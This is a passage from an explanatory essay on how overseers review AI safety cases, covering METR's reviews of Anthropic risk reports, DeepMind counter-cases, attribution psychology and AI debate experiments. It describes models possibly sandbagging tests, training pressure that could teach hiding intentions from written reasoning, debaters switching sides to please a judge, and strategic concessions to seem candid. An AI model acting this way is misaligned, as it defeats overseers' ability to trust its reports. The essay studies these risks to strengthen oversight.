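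Readers can miss how doubts add up when they are listed separately, so the reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case doesn't justify deployment. In the first, they argued that DeepMind relied too heavily on its tests. None of the tests had a fatal flaw, but the situational-awareness tests covered little ground, the stealth tests overlapped, and DeepMind hadn't shown that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming. In the second, they challenged the comparison between overseeing AI systems and overseeing employees. AI systems work faster and at greater scale, copies of a system can all make the same mistake, and people who check a lot of output get tired and start trusting it. In the third, they argued that tests of a finished product aren't enough without evidence about how the developer built it and how the organisation manages safety.

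DeepMind clarified its top claim before the review and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. But the reviewers completed only one round of criticism, so they produced a list of doubts without the answers the method requires. With closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material before spending more time on it.

### When the argument fails but the conclusion holds

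METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has had more contact with the developer it reviews. Its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports began with *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR judges separately whether a report's reasoning is sound, whether the report presents enough information, and whether its conclusion is right. It classes objections as minor, significant or critical, where critical means likely to change the conclusion.

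| METR's review | Subject | Verdict on the conclusion | Verdict on the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed that the risk was low | Strong enough, with three significant issues |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible | Several weak subclaims |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research | Agreed that the risk was very low | Evidence inadequate |
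| November 2026 | Automated research by models as of July 2026 | Agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models might have crossed an early warning threshold | Public wording less informative than it could have been |

The first review is good evidence for turning objections into claims that someone must check. METR asked Anthropic whether training had put pressure on Claude's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Such pressure could teach a model to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning. Anthropic replied that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

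In May 2026, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but disagreed with the argument for it. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of its older tests had become too easy to be informative. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The main objection to this question in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answers as sixteen who thought it was 1%.

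The survey also shows how a developer can treat a doubt as settled too easily. Anthropic contacted the five employees who initially gave a higher answer, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR called this a significant issue, then removed the criticism from an updated version of the review because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, though it had received only summaries of the conversations. It also noted that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than in a survey.

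Fixing the 50% problem would take a better survey, not a correction to the wording. METR wrote that it would probably disagree with the conclusion of Anthropic's report if it had only the evidence in that report. It agreed because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't automate research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. METR (2026) had reasoned similarly in its March review of the sabotage report, writing that weeks of public use without a major incident had made it more confident.

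An undercutting defeater removes support for a conclusion without providing evidence against it. Suppose an overseer first estimated a 10% chance that a system had a serious flaw, and a survey then lowered her estimate to 4%. If she learns the survey was worthless, she should go back to 10%, and she would need evidence of an actual flaw to go higher. A 10% chance may still be too high to approve the release, so a failed safety case can be a good reason to refuse even when the system is probably sound.

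METR's agreement was informative because METR could have disagreed. An appointed critic who found the same problems with the survey would still have had to argue that the model was dangerous. Anthropic's power to veto publication of the May review did limit METR's freedom, but Anthropic didn't use that power or remove anything.

One of METR's objections became more important later. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because the model couldn't fully automate AI research. METR replied that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it, for example by running every experiment while people chose the direction. By November, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed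 most of the speed-up to AI, even though AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. METR and Anthropic may still have been right about Opus 4.6, an earlier model, but an overseer who kept only METR's agreement and discarded its objections would have lost a useful warning about later models.

### A true claim can still mislead

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated research. According to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation could plausibly explain the increase. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

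In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described a large speed-up from AI, but by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from one of the leading indicators in the private report that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97.

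An overseer who checked only whether that indicator was below 2 would have marked the public claim as correct. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of July 2026 might plausibly have crossed the threshold already, but that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. Reviewers should therefore object to a claim that leaves a false impression, even if it is accurate as written.

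### What reviewers can see

Reviewers can only check evidence they can see. DeepMind's reviewers had little beyond its published documents. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. METR's later team had what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". It spent eleven weeks studying internal data and held about fifteen interviews with staff. But Anthropic could decline individual requests, and Brinsa notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, partway through the review, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided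 its computing power between safety and capabilities.

Public readers had even less evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up. METR could describe some of what it had seen but not show it. Readers therefore had to decide how far to trust METR, a judgment this method is supposed to make unnecessary.

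METR took no payment from Anthropic and kept control of its conclusions. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, so a reviewer who is free to object may still have a reason not to.

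Reviewers face unclear claims as well as missing evidence. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) criticizes AI companies for not making structured, standard claims about safety that an outsider could cleanly verify. Reviewers must therefore spend much of their time working out what the developer is claiming, as DeepMind's reviewers did when they had to define "severe harm".

### Why counting doubts isn't enough

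The number of open defeaters is a poor guide to whether an overseer should accept a safety case. An earlier version of METR's October 2025 review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones, while the published version listed 9 and 3. Some of the issues in the published version were new, so the drop doesn't show how many Anthropic had resolved. The totals also don't measure how dangerous the model was. A case with 30 doubts about its wording may be much safer to accept than a case with one doubt about whether the emergency shutdown works.

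Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate overall confidence instead. They took a small fragment of a safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold for the main claim to hold. If the components are independent and each is right with probability p, the whole fragment is right with probability p⁷, so 95% confidence in the fragment requires p to be about 99.3%. A more cautious method adds up the doubts. Seven doubts of 0.7% each total 4.9%, which again leaves about 95%.

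A complete safety case has many more components. If it had 50, each with 99.3% confidence, overall confidence would fall to about 70%. Independent arguments for the same claim could raise it. If two arguments each had a 10% chance of failing and shared no weakness, both would fail only 1% of the time. But Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone can justify 99.3% confidence in judgments about uncertain future events. They still found that trying to estimate confidence could improve a safety case, much as DeepMind's reviewers got more from weighing evidence than from the outputs.

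A developer can also raise confidence by claiming less. The claim that a system has at most a 2% chance of causing $1 billion in damage is easier to defend than the claim that it poses no cyber risk. In the monitoring example, the developer answered a doubt partly by adding the words "without administrator rights". The overseer should check whether the weaker claim is still strong enough to justify release.

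Doubts that nobody has written down are harder to deal with. In its March 2026 review, METR noted that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed some low-severity misbehaviour by Claude Opus 4.6, and suspected there might be more. An overseer can roughly estimate how many doubts are missing by having two reviewers work separately, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one reviewer lists 12 doubts and the other lists 10, with 4 in common. The second reviewer found a third of the first reviewer's doubts, so he may have found about a third of all the doubts, which suggests a total of 30. Together they listed 18, so about 12 are missing. The true number is probably higher, because both reviewers tend to notice the same obvious problems.

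### AI tools for raising and settling doubts

AI models can help find objections. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) used language models to look for defeaters, which are reasons an argument might fail, in the safety arguments for two systems. The models found some defeaters that experts already knew about and some plausible ones that the experts had not foreseen.

Objections that are easy to generate still take people time to check. Suppose a model writes 400 objections overnight and 5% of them are sound. If an engineer needs two hours to check each one, finding the 20 sound objections will take 800 hours, or 20 working weeks. If every unresolved objection prevents approval, a critic could use this delay to block a release. But if the overseer lets the developer dismiss weak-looking objections in bulk, some of the 20 sound ones may be dismissed too.

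Models could also help to rank doubts. Barrett and colleagues tested a version of the Delphi method in which language models played all the experts. In this method, experts give estimates, consider each other's reasoning and revise. Other people can rerun a panel of models and read its reasoning, which they can't easily do with human experts, but getting the same answer each time doesn't show that the answer is correct.

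Letting a model decide when a doubt has been answered would save the most work. In the monitoring example, the model would have to detect that the developer's reply about administrator rights addressed the claim but not the 2,000 sessions. If it accepted the reply because the reply sounded authoritative, it would close both doubts, and the overseer would see no unanswered doubts in the record.

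## Whether overseers can tell an assigned argument from a belief

The four approaches differ in how well an overseer must separate what an advocate says from what it thinks. To discount an advocate for its role, she has to know how much of its output the role explains. To pool sincere opinions, she has to recognise which opinions are sincere. An overseer who lets advocates contest the question, or who turns their objections into claims to check, shouldn't need either skill. But she will judge poorly if she can't help reading belief into an argument, or if she stops listening once she learns it was assigned. Psychologists and historians have recorded people doing both, and some AI judges behave similarly.

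### Readers who knew about the assignment

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 students at Duke University a short exam answer about Castro's Cuba and asked them to estimate its author's true opinion. Some students read that the exam question had assigned the author a side, and others that the author had chosen one. In a second experiment, with 97 students, the text was the opening speech for a college debate, and the team's adviser had either assigned the speaker a side or let the speaker pick one.

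Estimates could range from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour). The students' own attitudes averaged about 32.

| What readers saw | Estimate when the author defended Castro | Estimate when the author attacked Castro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam answer, side chosen | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| Exam answer, side assigned | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |
| Debate speech, side chosen | 57.7 | 22.9 | 34.8 |
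| Debate speech, side assigned | 41.3 | 23.7 | 17.6 |

In both experiments, knowing that the speech was assigned only halved the gap between readers' estimates for the two sides. The gap would have been zero if readers had thought an assigned speech revealed nothing about its author.

Readers of an assigned speech in favour of Castro understood that the speaker had little choice, rating the speaker's freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Some readers first had to write an assigned speech themselves, but this made no systematic difference to their estimates of the speaker's attitude. To test whether readers were giving the author credit for having thought of the arguments, Jones and Harris ran a third experiment. They played recordings about racial segregation by speakers who had supposedly received a list of ready-made arguments. Listeners still inferred the speakers'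 attitudes from the assigned side.

Readers disagreed most about the views of writers who had been told to defend Castro, an unpopular position at the time. In the exam experiment, the standard deviation of their estimates was about 12 points, compared with 3 or 4 in the other conditions. Some readers apparently took the essay as the writer's real opinion, while others dismissed it because it was assigned. Readers may have relied on their own opinions instead. In the debate experiment, readers' own attitudes correlated at 0.93 with those they attributed to the speaker, although there were only seven readers in that condition. The correlation disappeared among readers who had first written an assigned speech in favour of Castro. An overseer could similarly write half a page for the side she finds less plausible before she opens the memos.

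A much larger study, with about 7,200 people from several countries, replicated the main effect. Participants read an essay for or against capital punishment and then learned that its author had been assigned that side. Their estimates of the author's real attitude still differed by about 1.8 standard deviations between the two essays.

### What an assigned essay can reveal

A reader may be justified in inferring a writer's beliefs from an assigned essay. Jennings (2010), in *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*, uses Bayes' theorem to show that the essay is uninformative only if whoever assigned the sides ignored what the writers thought, and the instruction was equally compelling whatever a writer believed. A company that appoints its best-known sceptic as critic violates the first condition. The second fails if people write more weakly for a side they reject.

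Readers seem to assume that they do. Jennings models this by letting a be the author's attitude, p the position requested and s the strength of the instruction, from 0 (none) to 1 (irresistible). The average position of the essay is then

a(1 − s) + ps.

Suppose a critic is assigned to argue that a system is dangerous, a position scored +2, and that the assignment and the critic's own belief influence the memo equally (s = 0.5). A critic who privately thinks the system is safe (−2) will on average write a neutral memo (0), while one who agrees with the assignment will average +2. If memos vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1, a memo scored +2 is about 7.4 times as likely to come from the critic who agrees. If the assignment has more influence (s = 0.9), the averages are 1.6 and 2, and the same memo is only 1.08 times as likely to come from that critic.

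Jennings found that the model fitted the answers of 127 students well when s was 0.75. The students' reasoning was roughly consistent with their assumptions, so their errors probably came from the assumptions. In studies where people were told which side to argue in an essay, readers guessed that the writers' views were closer to the essays than the writers themselves reported. People evidently comply with such instructions more fully than readers expect. A language model that will write fluently for either side on request probably complies more fully still, so an overseer who judges it by what she expects of people will overestimate how much a forceful memo reveals about what the model believes.

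A half-hearted memo may reveal more about what its author believes. Jones and Harris showed some readers a speech that balanced arguments for and against Castro. Readers rated the speaker as more pro-Castro when the instructions were to attack Castro (about 40) than when they were to defend him (33). They took a failure to follow instructions as a sign of disagreement, and Jennings's model supports that inference. With s at 0.75, an author who is asked for a position of +2 but delivers only +1 probably leans slightly the other way.

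### Dissenters whom leaders heard and ignored

Overseers can also wrongly treat a serious warning as a performance. George Ball, an under secretary of state, repeatedly told President Lyndon Johnson that American policy in Vietnam was mistaken. Time's *Pentagon Papers* cites a memo he sent on 1 July 1965. The American Conservative's *Where Is Joe Biden’s ‘Devil’s Advocate’?* recounts that he became known inside the administration as "the Devil's Advocate".

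The historian James Thomson, who had worked at the State Department and on the National Security Council staff, thought that calling Ball the in-house devil's advocate helped to neutralise him. *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968) describes how colleagues encouraged Ball in the role and invited him to speak from time to time while the escalation went on. This let Ball feel he had done his duty and everyone else feel they had heard the other side.

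Ball meant what he said, but his colleagues treated him as if he had been assigned to dissent. Nemeth's experiments suggest why that might matter, because listeners benefited less from a dissenter who had been assigned the role, even when they knew she believed her case. But Thomson's account is one insider's interpretation, and Johnson might have ignored Ball even if no one had called him a devil's advocate.

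Israel's military intelligence directorate includes Ipcha Mistabra, the Devil's Advocate Unit, whose job is to question the army's assessments. In the three weeks before Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023, the head of the unit warned four times that Hamas might soon start a confrontation, according to a television report summarised in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. In late September he wrote twice to all the senior decision-makers in the army and the government.

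A study by IDA, an American defence research institute, found that junior analysts and border sentries had also raised the alarm on several occasions, and commanders ignored them too. Nobody had assigned them to disagree, so the assigned critic's job may not be why he was ignored. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) argues instead that political leaders' worldviews and priorities determine which warnings they challenge, discount or ignore. If that is right, they would have ignored a sincere critic as well.

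The recipients should have judged the four warnings by how often the unit normally sent them. Suppose it sent an average of one every three weeks in quiet times. Four or more in three weeks would then arrive by chance only about 2% of the time, and the burst would itself be a reason for alarm. If the average were three, four or more would arrive 35% of the time. A leader who has stopped paying attention to a routine critic won't notice when the critic's behaviour changes. Even if the number of warnings is normal, one of them may contain a fact that she could check.

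Jurors can be similarly dismissive of paid experts. In mock-trial experiments, the psychologists Joel Cooper and Isaac Neuhaus found that people neither liked nor believed experts who charged high fees and testified often, which they called the "hired gun" effect. Some suspicion of a paid expert is reasonable, but the size of the fee is a crude measure of how far to distrust a particular finding, since a laboratory may charge a lot because it is good. If each side pays its expert about the same, distrusting both doesn't help the juror decide between them, and she still has to compare what they found.

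### Five pairs of AI models

An AI judge that hears a critic object can check the objection or just note that somebody disagrees. Elasky and colleagues compared these two behaviours in an experiment with five pairings of a stronger debater and a weaker judge. Three pairings worked on 976 competitive programming problems, and two worked on 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. The researchers could establish the right verdict by running hidden tests on the programs and comparing the puzzle answers with the correct grids.

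In their version of debate, one copy of the stronger model, the proposer, wrote an answer and defended it. Another copy, the critic, decided whether it agreed with the answer and argued accordingly. The judge saw the problem, the answer and the arguments, then ruled the answer correct or incorrect. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer defended its own answer without a critic.

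Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages a judge's F1 scores for right answers and wrong answers, so that both groups count equally. For each group, F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of answers the judge correctly put in the group, FP the number it wrongly put there and FN the number it wrongly left out. If 75 of 100 answers are right and a judge approves them all, it is 75% accurate, but its F1 is 0.86 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.43.

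The researchers also had Claude Opus read the judges' reasoning and record whether the judges had checked anything themselves. The percentages below are for correct verdicts.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
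| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

When the judge was given simpler instructions, the first pairing's gain fell to 7.3 points, so the three successful pairings gained between 7 and 16 points. Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting wrong answers more often. With the Gemini models, for example, the judge endorsed a wrong answer in 18.3% of consultancies and 8.3% of debates.

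Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the critic is better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is from the answer alone, and when the judge verifies the critic's objection rather than summarising it as testimony. In the two pairings that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once the critic had spoken.

In all five pairings, the debater was better at checking answers than at producing them, but this wasn't enough. The pairings differed in whether the critic knew something that the judge didn't.

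### Checking an objection and repeating it

One programming problem from the experiment asks for a tree with a given number of nodes and a given total of subtree sizes. The proposer's program rejected a total only if it was smaller than the number of nodes, n. Without a critic, the judge checked off the sample inputs and one trivial case, then approved the program. When the critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, the judge worked out the bound for itself and constructed a case that neither debater had tried, with three nodes and a total of three. The program would have accepted this request and built a tree with a total of five, so the judge rejected the program.

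In another problem, the gpt-oss critic correctly objected that the program failed when the input was 0, where it printed 4 instead of 1. The critic mistakenly said that it printed 0, but this didn't affect the verdict. The judge drew up a table that included a special rule for zero, which the program didn't contain. It then dismissed the objection and approved the program with 99% confidence. An overseer who glanced at the table might have thought the judge had checked the objection.

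Critics also raise false objections. In one puzzle, the critic worked out the right answer but misread a 6 in the proposer's matching answer as a 7 and rejected it, even after the proposer quoted the row again. Such false objections made up under 2% of the critics' decisions in the puzzles and between 3% and 11% in the programming problems. An overseer therefore has to check an objection even when the critic was free to agree.

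Speeches after the critic's opening hardly helped the judge. In the three successful pairings, its verdict after seeing only the opening matched its verdict after a full debate 94% to 99% of the time. For the Claude models, the opening-only version cost about $0.76 a puzzle and the full debate $1.55. These results concern only judging, and the later speeches might still be useful for training models.

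Warning the judge about bias didn't reliably help either. The original instructions told judges to treat the proposer's defence as biased, to trace an example themselves, to reject an answer only if they had a concrete failing input, and to lean towards approval when in doubt. Removing all four raised the Qwen3.5-35B judge's consultancy score from 0.69 to 0.77 but lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores in every format, though part of that drop may have come from badly formatted replies. The researchers removed the instructions together, so they couldn't measure the effect of the bias warning alone. Still, an overseer shouldn't assume that telling an AI judge to be sceptical will make it more accurate.

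The critic helped less when the judge was stronger. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, the judge's score in consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81, while its score in debate stayed at about 0.84.

There are two reasons for caution in applying these findings to assigned advocates. The experiment had only five pairings, and the same two failed to meet either condition, so it can't show whether a judge that checks would benefit from a critic no better than itself. More importantly, the critics were free to agree. In the successful pairings, the judge's accuracy ended up within about 3 points of the critic's, so much of the judge's gain may have come from adopting the critic's verdict. A critic who must object can offer only reasons, and two of the judges failed to check the reasons they were given.

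### Whether the speaker keeps role and belief apart

A speaker's beliefs may affect how it argues or which side it picks. If so, the overseer could look for signs of those beliefs in its arguments and choices.

Carro and colleagues looked for such traces in four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash). They started with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project after realising that the military would probably use it for mass destruction. They put each question to each model five times, took its most common answer as its belief, then reworded the question to see whether the answer changed. They discarded every question on which any model was inconsistent, which left 145. So on more than half of the questions, at least one model had no stable opinion for an overseer to discover.

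Next they told a model that it would have to persuade a judge, described the judge as likely to disagree with the model's belief, and let it choose which side to defend. The models often switched to the side they expected the judge to favour, but rarely switched without the description. Claude and Gemini switched more often in consultancy, where they had no opponent, and the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

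This weakens the case for assuming that someone who freely chooses a side believes it, which is also a problem for open consultancy. An overseer can reduce the problem by not revealing her own leanings. In the release example, she should not share her 10% estimate until the critics have chosen what to argue.

The models then argued before a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, instructed to be objective. The models did better when arguing the side they believed, which Carro and colleagues take as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

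Debaters arguing for their own beliefs may also have won because the judge already shared those beliefs, even if belief did nothing to improve their arguments. Haiku, the judge, chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time in debates, no matter who argued for it, and the researchers suspect that its own opinions played a large part. Some of the questions were lopsided, such as whether a student should look up answers during an online exam, and the judge and the debaters probably agreed about many of these. Without correct answers to compare against, the experiment can't separate this explanation from the possibility that belief improved the arguments.

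The quality ratings, however, favored arguments written against the debater's own belief. The rater, GPT-5-chat, found them clearer and more relevant, and tended to judge them better supported by evidence and more critical of the opponent. An overseer who took a well-made argument as a sign of sincerity would therefore have been wrong more often than right. The researchers mention that lying takes people more effort and often produces longer, more elaborate stories, but they don't know whether anything similar happens in AI models.

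Speaking order also affected who won. In some debates, the second speaker could read the first speaker's latest argument before replying, and always had the last word. Each pair of models held 290 of these debates, and in five of the six pairs, the second speaker won far more than half. Each model spoke first in some debates and second in others, so a difference in skill can't explain the result. An overseer can avoid this bias by having both sides submit their arguments at the same time.

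Being assigned a side can change what people believe, as Schwardmann and colleagues found at debating tournaments. After an hour of hearing each other's arguments, the two sides' beliefs still differed by more than chance would explain, and offering ten times as much money for accurate answers didn't remove the effect. Debate may therefore help the judge without undoing the assignment's effect on the debaters' beliefs.

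Professional training doesn't prevent this either. Daniel Murrie and colleagues ran an experiment in which forensic psychologists and psychiatrists working for either the prosecution or the defence scored the same offenders. Where the two sides' scores differed most, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give the offender a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. The difference was generally larger on a checklist of psychopathic traits, which requires a good deal of judgment, than on a form that relies mostly on facts such as age and past convictions.

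The experts had no instructions to favour anyone, and many presumably believed their scores, so asking whether they were sincere would not have revealed the bias. An overseer who hires a reviewer should ask for measurements that leave less room for judgment, and she could avoid telling the reviewer which side is paying.

### Which cues to trust

The most useful sign of what an assigned advocate believes is something it says against its role. Suppose the critic in the release example, who must object, volunteers that it tried to make the system leak customers' data and couldn't. If such a critic would say this with probability 0.2 when the system is sound and 0.04 when it has a serious flaw, the concession is five times as likely if the system is sound. It therefore lowers the overseer's estimate of a flaw from 10% to about 2%. An equally fluent attack on the system might barely change the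 overseer's estimate.

That figure of 5 depends on the critic having no reason to concede. A critic who knows that overseers reward candour can concede a minor point to seem honest about the major ones, and reinforcement learning could teach an AI critic to do the same. The overseer should therefore give more weight to a concession that hurts the critic's case than to one that doesn't.

An overseer can learn something from a critic who was free to agree, if the critic didn't know what the overseer wanted to hear and had nothing to gain from either answer. With an AI model, the overseer can ask the question repeatedly in different words, in conversations that don't mention a judge or a side. Inconsistent answers would show that there is no settled opinion to rely on. Consistent answers are weaker evidence that there is one, because a model that has learned to give reassuring answers may give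 the same one every time.

Confidence, polish and having the last word are poor guides to whether a speaker believes an argument. So is the overseer's feeling that a speaker whose view resembles her own must be sincere. *Ability or luck*, a systematic review of how people explain others' success, reports that reflective people and people who feel accountable make fewer errors of this kind, while stress and exhaustion can lead to more. An overseer who has to read several safety cases in a few days is likely to rely on the impression their authors make.

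Elasky and colleagues recommend testing an AI judge before relying on debate, by measuring whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge verifies what the critic says. An overseer could have a colleague test her in the same way, by mixing 40 old objections into her reading, 20 sound and 20 invented, all written by the same assigned critic in the same confident style. If she upholds 15 of the sound objections and 4 of the invented ones, she is responding to their content. If she upholds 12 of each, she is responding to something else and should hand the checking to someone who can do it.

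## Whether the true side wins before real judges

The case for debate rests on the premise that a true answer is easier to defend than a false one. Researchers test this premise by giving judges questions with known answers and counting how often the side with the right answer wins. If that side usually wins, an overseer can treat a verdict as evidence even when she can't follow every argument. Most tests so far have used people or ordinary AI models as debaters, without training them to persuade a particular judge.

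### Early experiments

The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about long stories, with a bonus whenever a judge picked their answer. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds to look at the story. They were more accurate when they saw quotations the writers had chosen, but adding the writers' arguments didn't improve accuracy further.

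Neither argument responded to the other, so the group added a round of counter-arguments. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), judges answered correctly 74.8% of the time when they saw only quotations and 72.2% of the time when they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that could be due to chance.

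Michael and colleagues used questions from the same collection but did not show the judges the story. When the debaters were people, most of them from a university debating team, judges did better with debate than with consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced the people, judges did equally well with both, partly because GPT-4 was unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Human consultants defending the wrong answer fooled their judges 40% of the time.

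Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that debate between AI models clearly improved judges' accuracy. For each speech, their best debater wrote 16 drafts, and another model picked the most persuasive one. Like the judge, that model hadn't read the story being debated.

| Experiment | Judges | Right without arguments | Right after consultancy | Right after debate |
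|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, human debaters, two rounds | People who could skim the story | 75% | – | 72% |
| 2023, human debaters | People | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| 2023, GPT-4 debaters | People | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| 2024, AI debaters | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| 2024, AI debaters | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also tested the premise directly in a tournament of 20 AI debaters. Models won more often when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive models. Judges were therefore more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. In consultancy, by contrast, picking the most persuasive drafts helped consultants more when they were wrong, and the judge's accuracy fell.

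When the false side won a debate, the true side had often argued poorly. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the judges' mistakes, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. In a quarter of the mistakes, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. A side may therefore lose only because its advocate was weak, so an overseer should check that both advocates are competent before giving the result much weight.

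### What hidden information contributes

In all these successes, the debaters had read a story that the judge hadn't. This helps debate in two ways. The judge starts with almost no idea of the answer, so she has a lot to learn from the debaters, and one quotation may settle the question. The debaters can also give her verified quotations, which she can believe without trusting them. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without these, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story.

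In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate with and without hidden information. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated questions from nine datasets before AI judges no stronger than itself. In three datasets, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. Debate made these judges more accurate than they were on their own, but less accurate than judges who read the article. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, so the debaters could only have an advantage in ability. On these questions, debate improved the judges' accuracy slightly or not at all.

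Later results without hidden information are also mixed. Carro and colleagues found in 2026 that debate helped human judges but not most weaker AI judges. Elasky and colleagues found gains only where the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers.

The overseer of a new AI system may not have seen the test logs, and an advocate can fix that by showing them to her. She may also be unable to follow the mathematics in the safety case, and quoting it to her won't help her understand it.

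### What debate is better than

Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy in all nine collections, including those where judges did little or no better with debate than on their own. A consultant assigned the wrong answer can talk the judge out of a right answer she would have reached by herself, so debate can beat consultancy just by misleading her less.

According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), someone deciding whether to accept one AI model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. But unlike the consultant, an ordinary model isn't assigned the wrong answer half the time, so these experiments probably overstate how much that person would gain from a debate.

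When judges can't read the story themselves, comparing debate with consultancy can understate how useful debate is. Debate made Khan and colleagues' human judges 28 percentage points more accurate than they were with no help, but only 10 points more accurate than they were after a consultancy. Even a consultant arguing for the wrong answer had to quote the real story, and the judge could learn from those quotes.

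Some of debate's advantage comes from hearing both sides, even if they don't reply to each other. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), an AI judge answered 73.5% of easy questions correctly after hearing one consultant, 82.2% after hearing two who argued separately for opposite answers, and 82.5% after a debate. On hard questions the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. The speakers in that experiment were trained for the task, unlike those in the other experiments here. Still, the results suggest that an overseer who commissions a separate memo from each side gets nearly all of debate's advantage over a single consultant on easy questions, and a bit more than half of it on hard ones.

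An opponent matters more when the speaker can choose which answer to argue for. Open consultancy, where the speaker chooses an answer and argues for it unopposed, depends on right answers being easier to justify than wrong ones. But in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, judges found the consultant just as convincing when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. In open debate, where an opponent argues the other side, they accepted right choices slightly less often than in open consultancy but rejected wrong ones much more often.

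### Judges who already have an opinion

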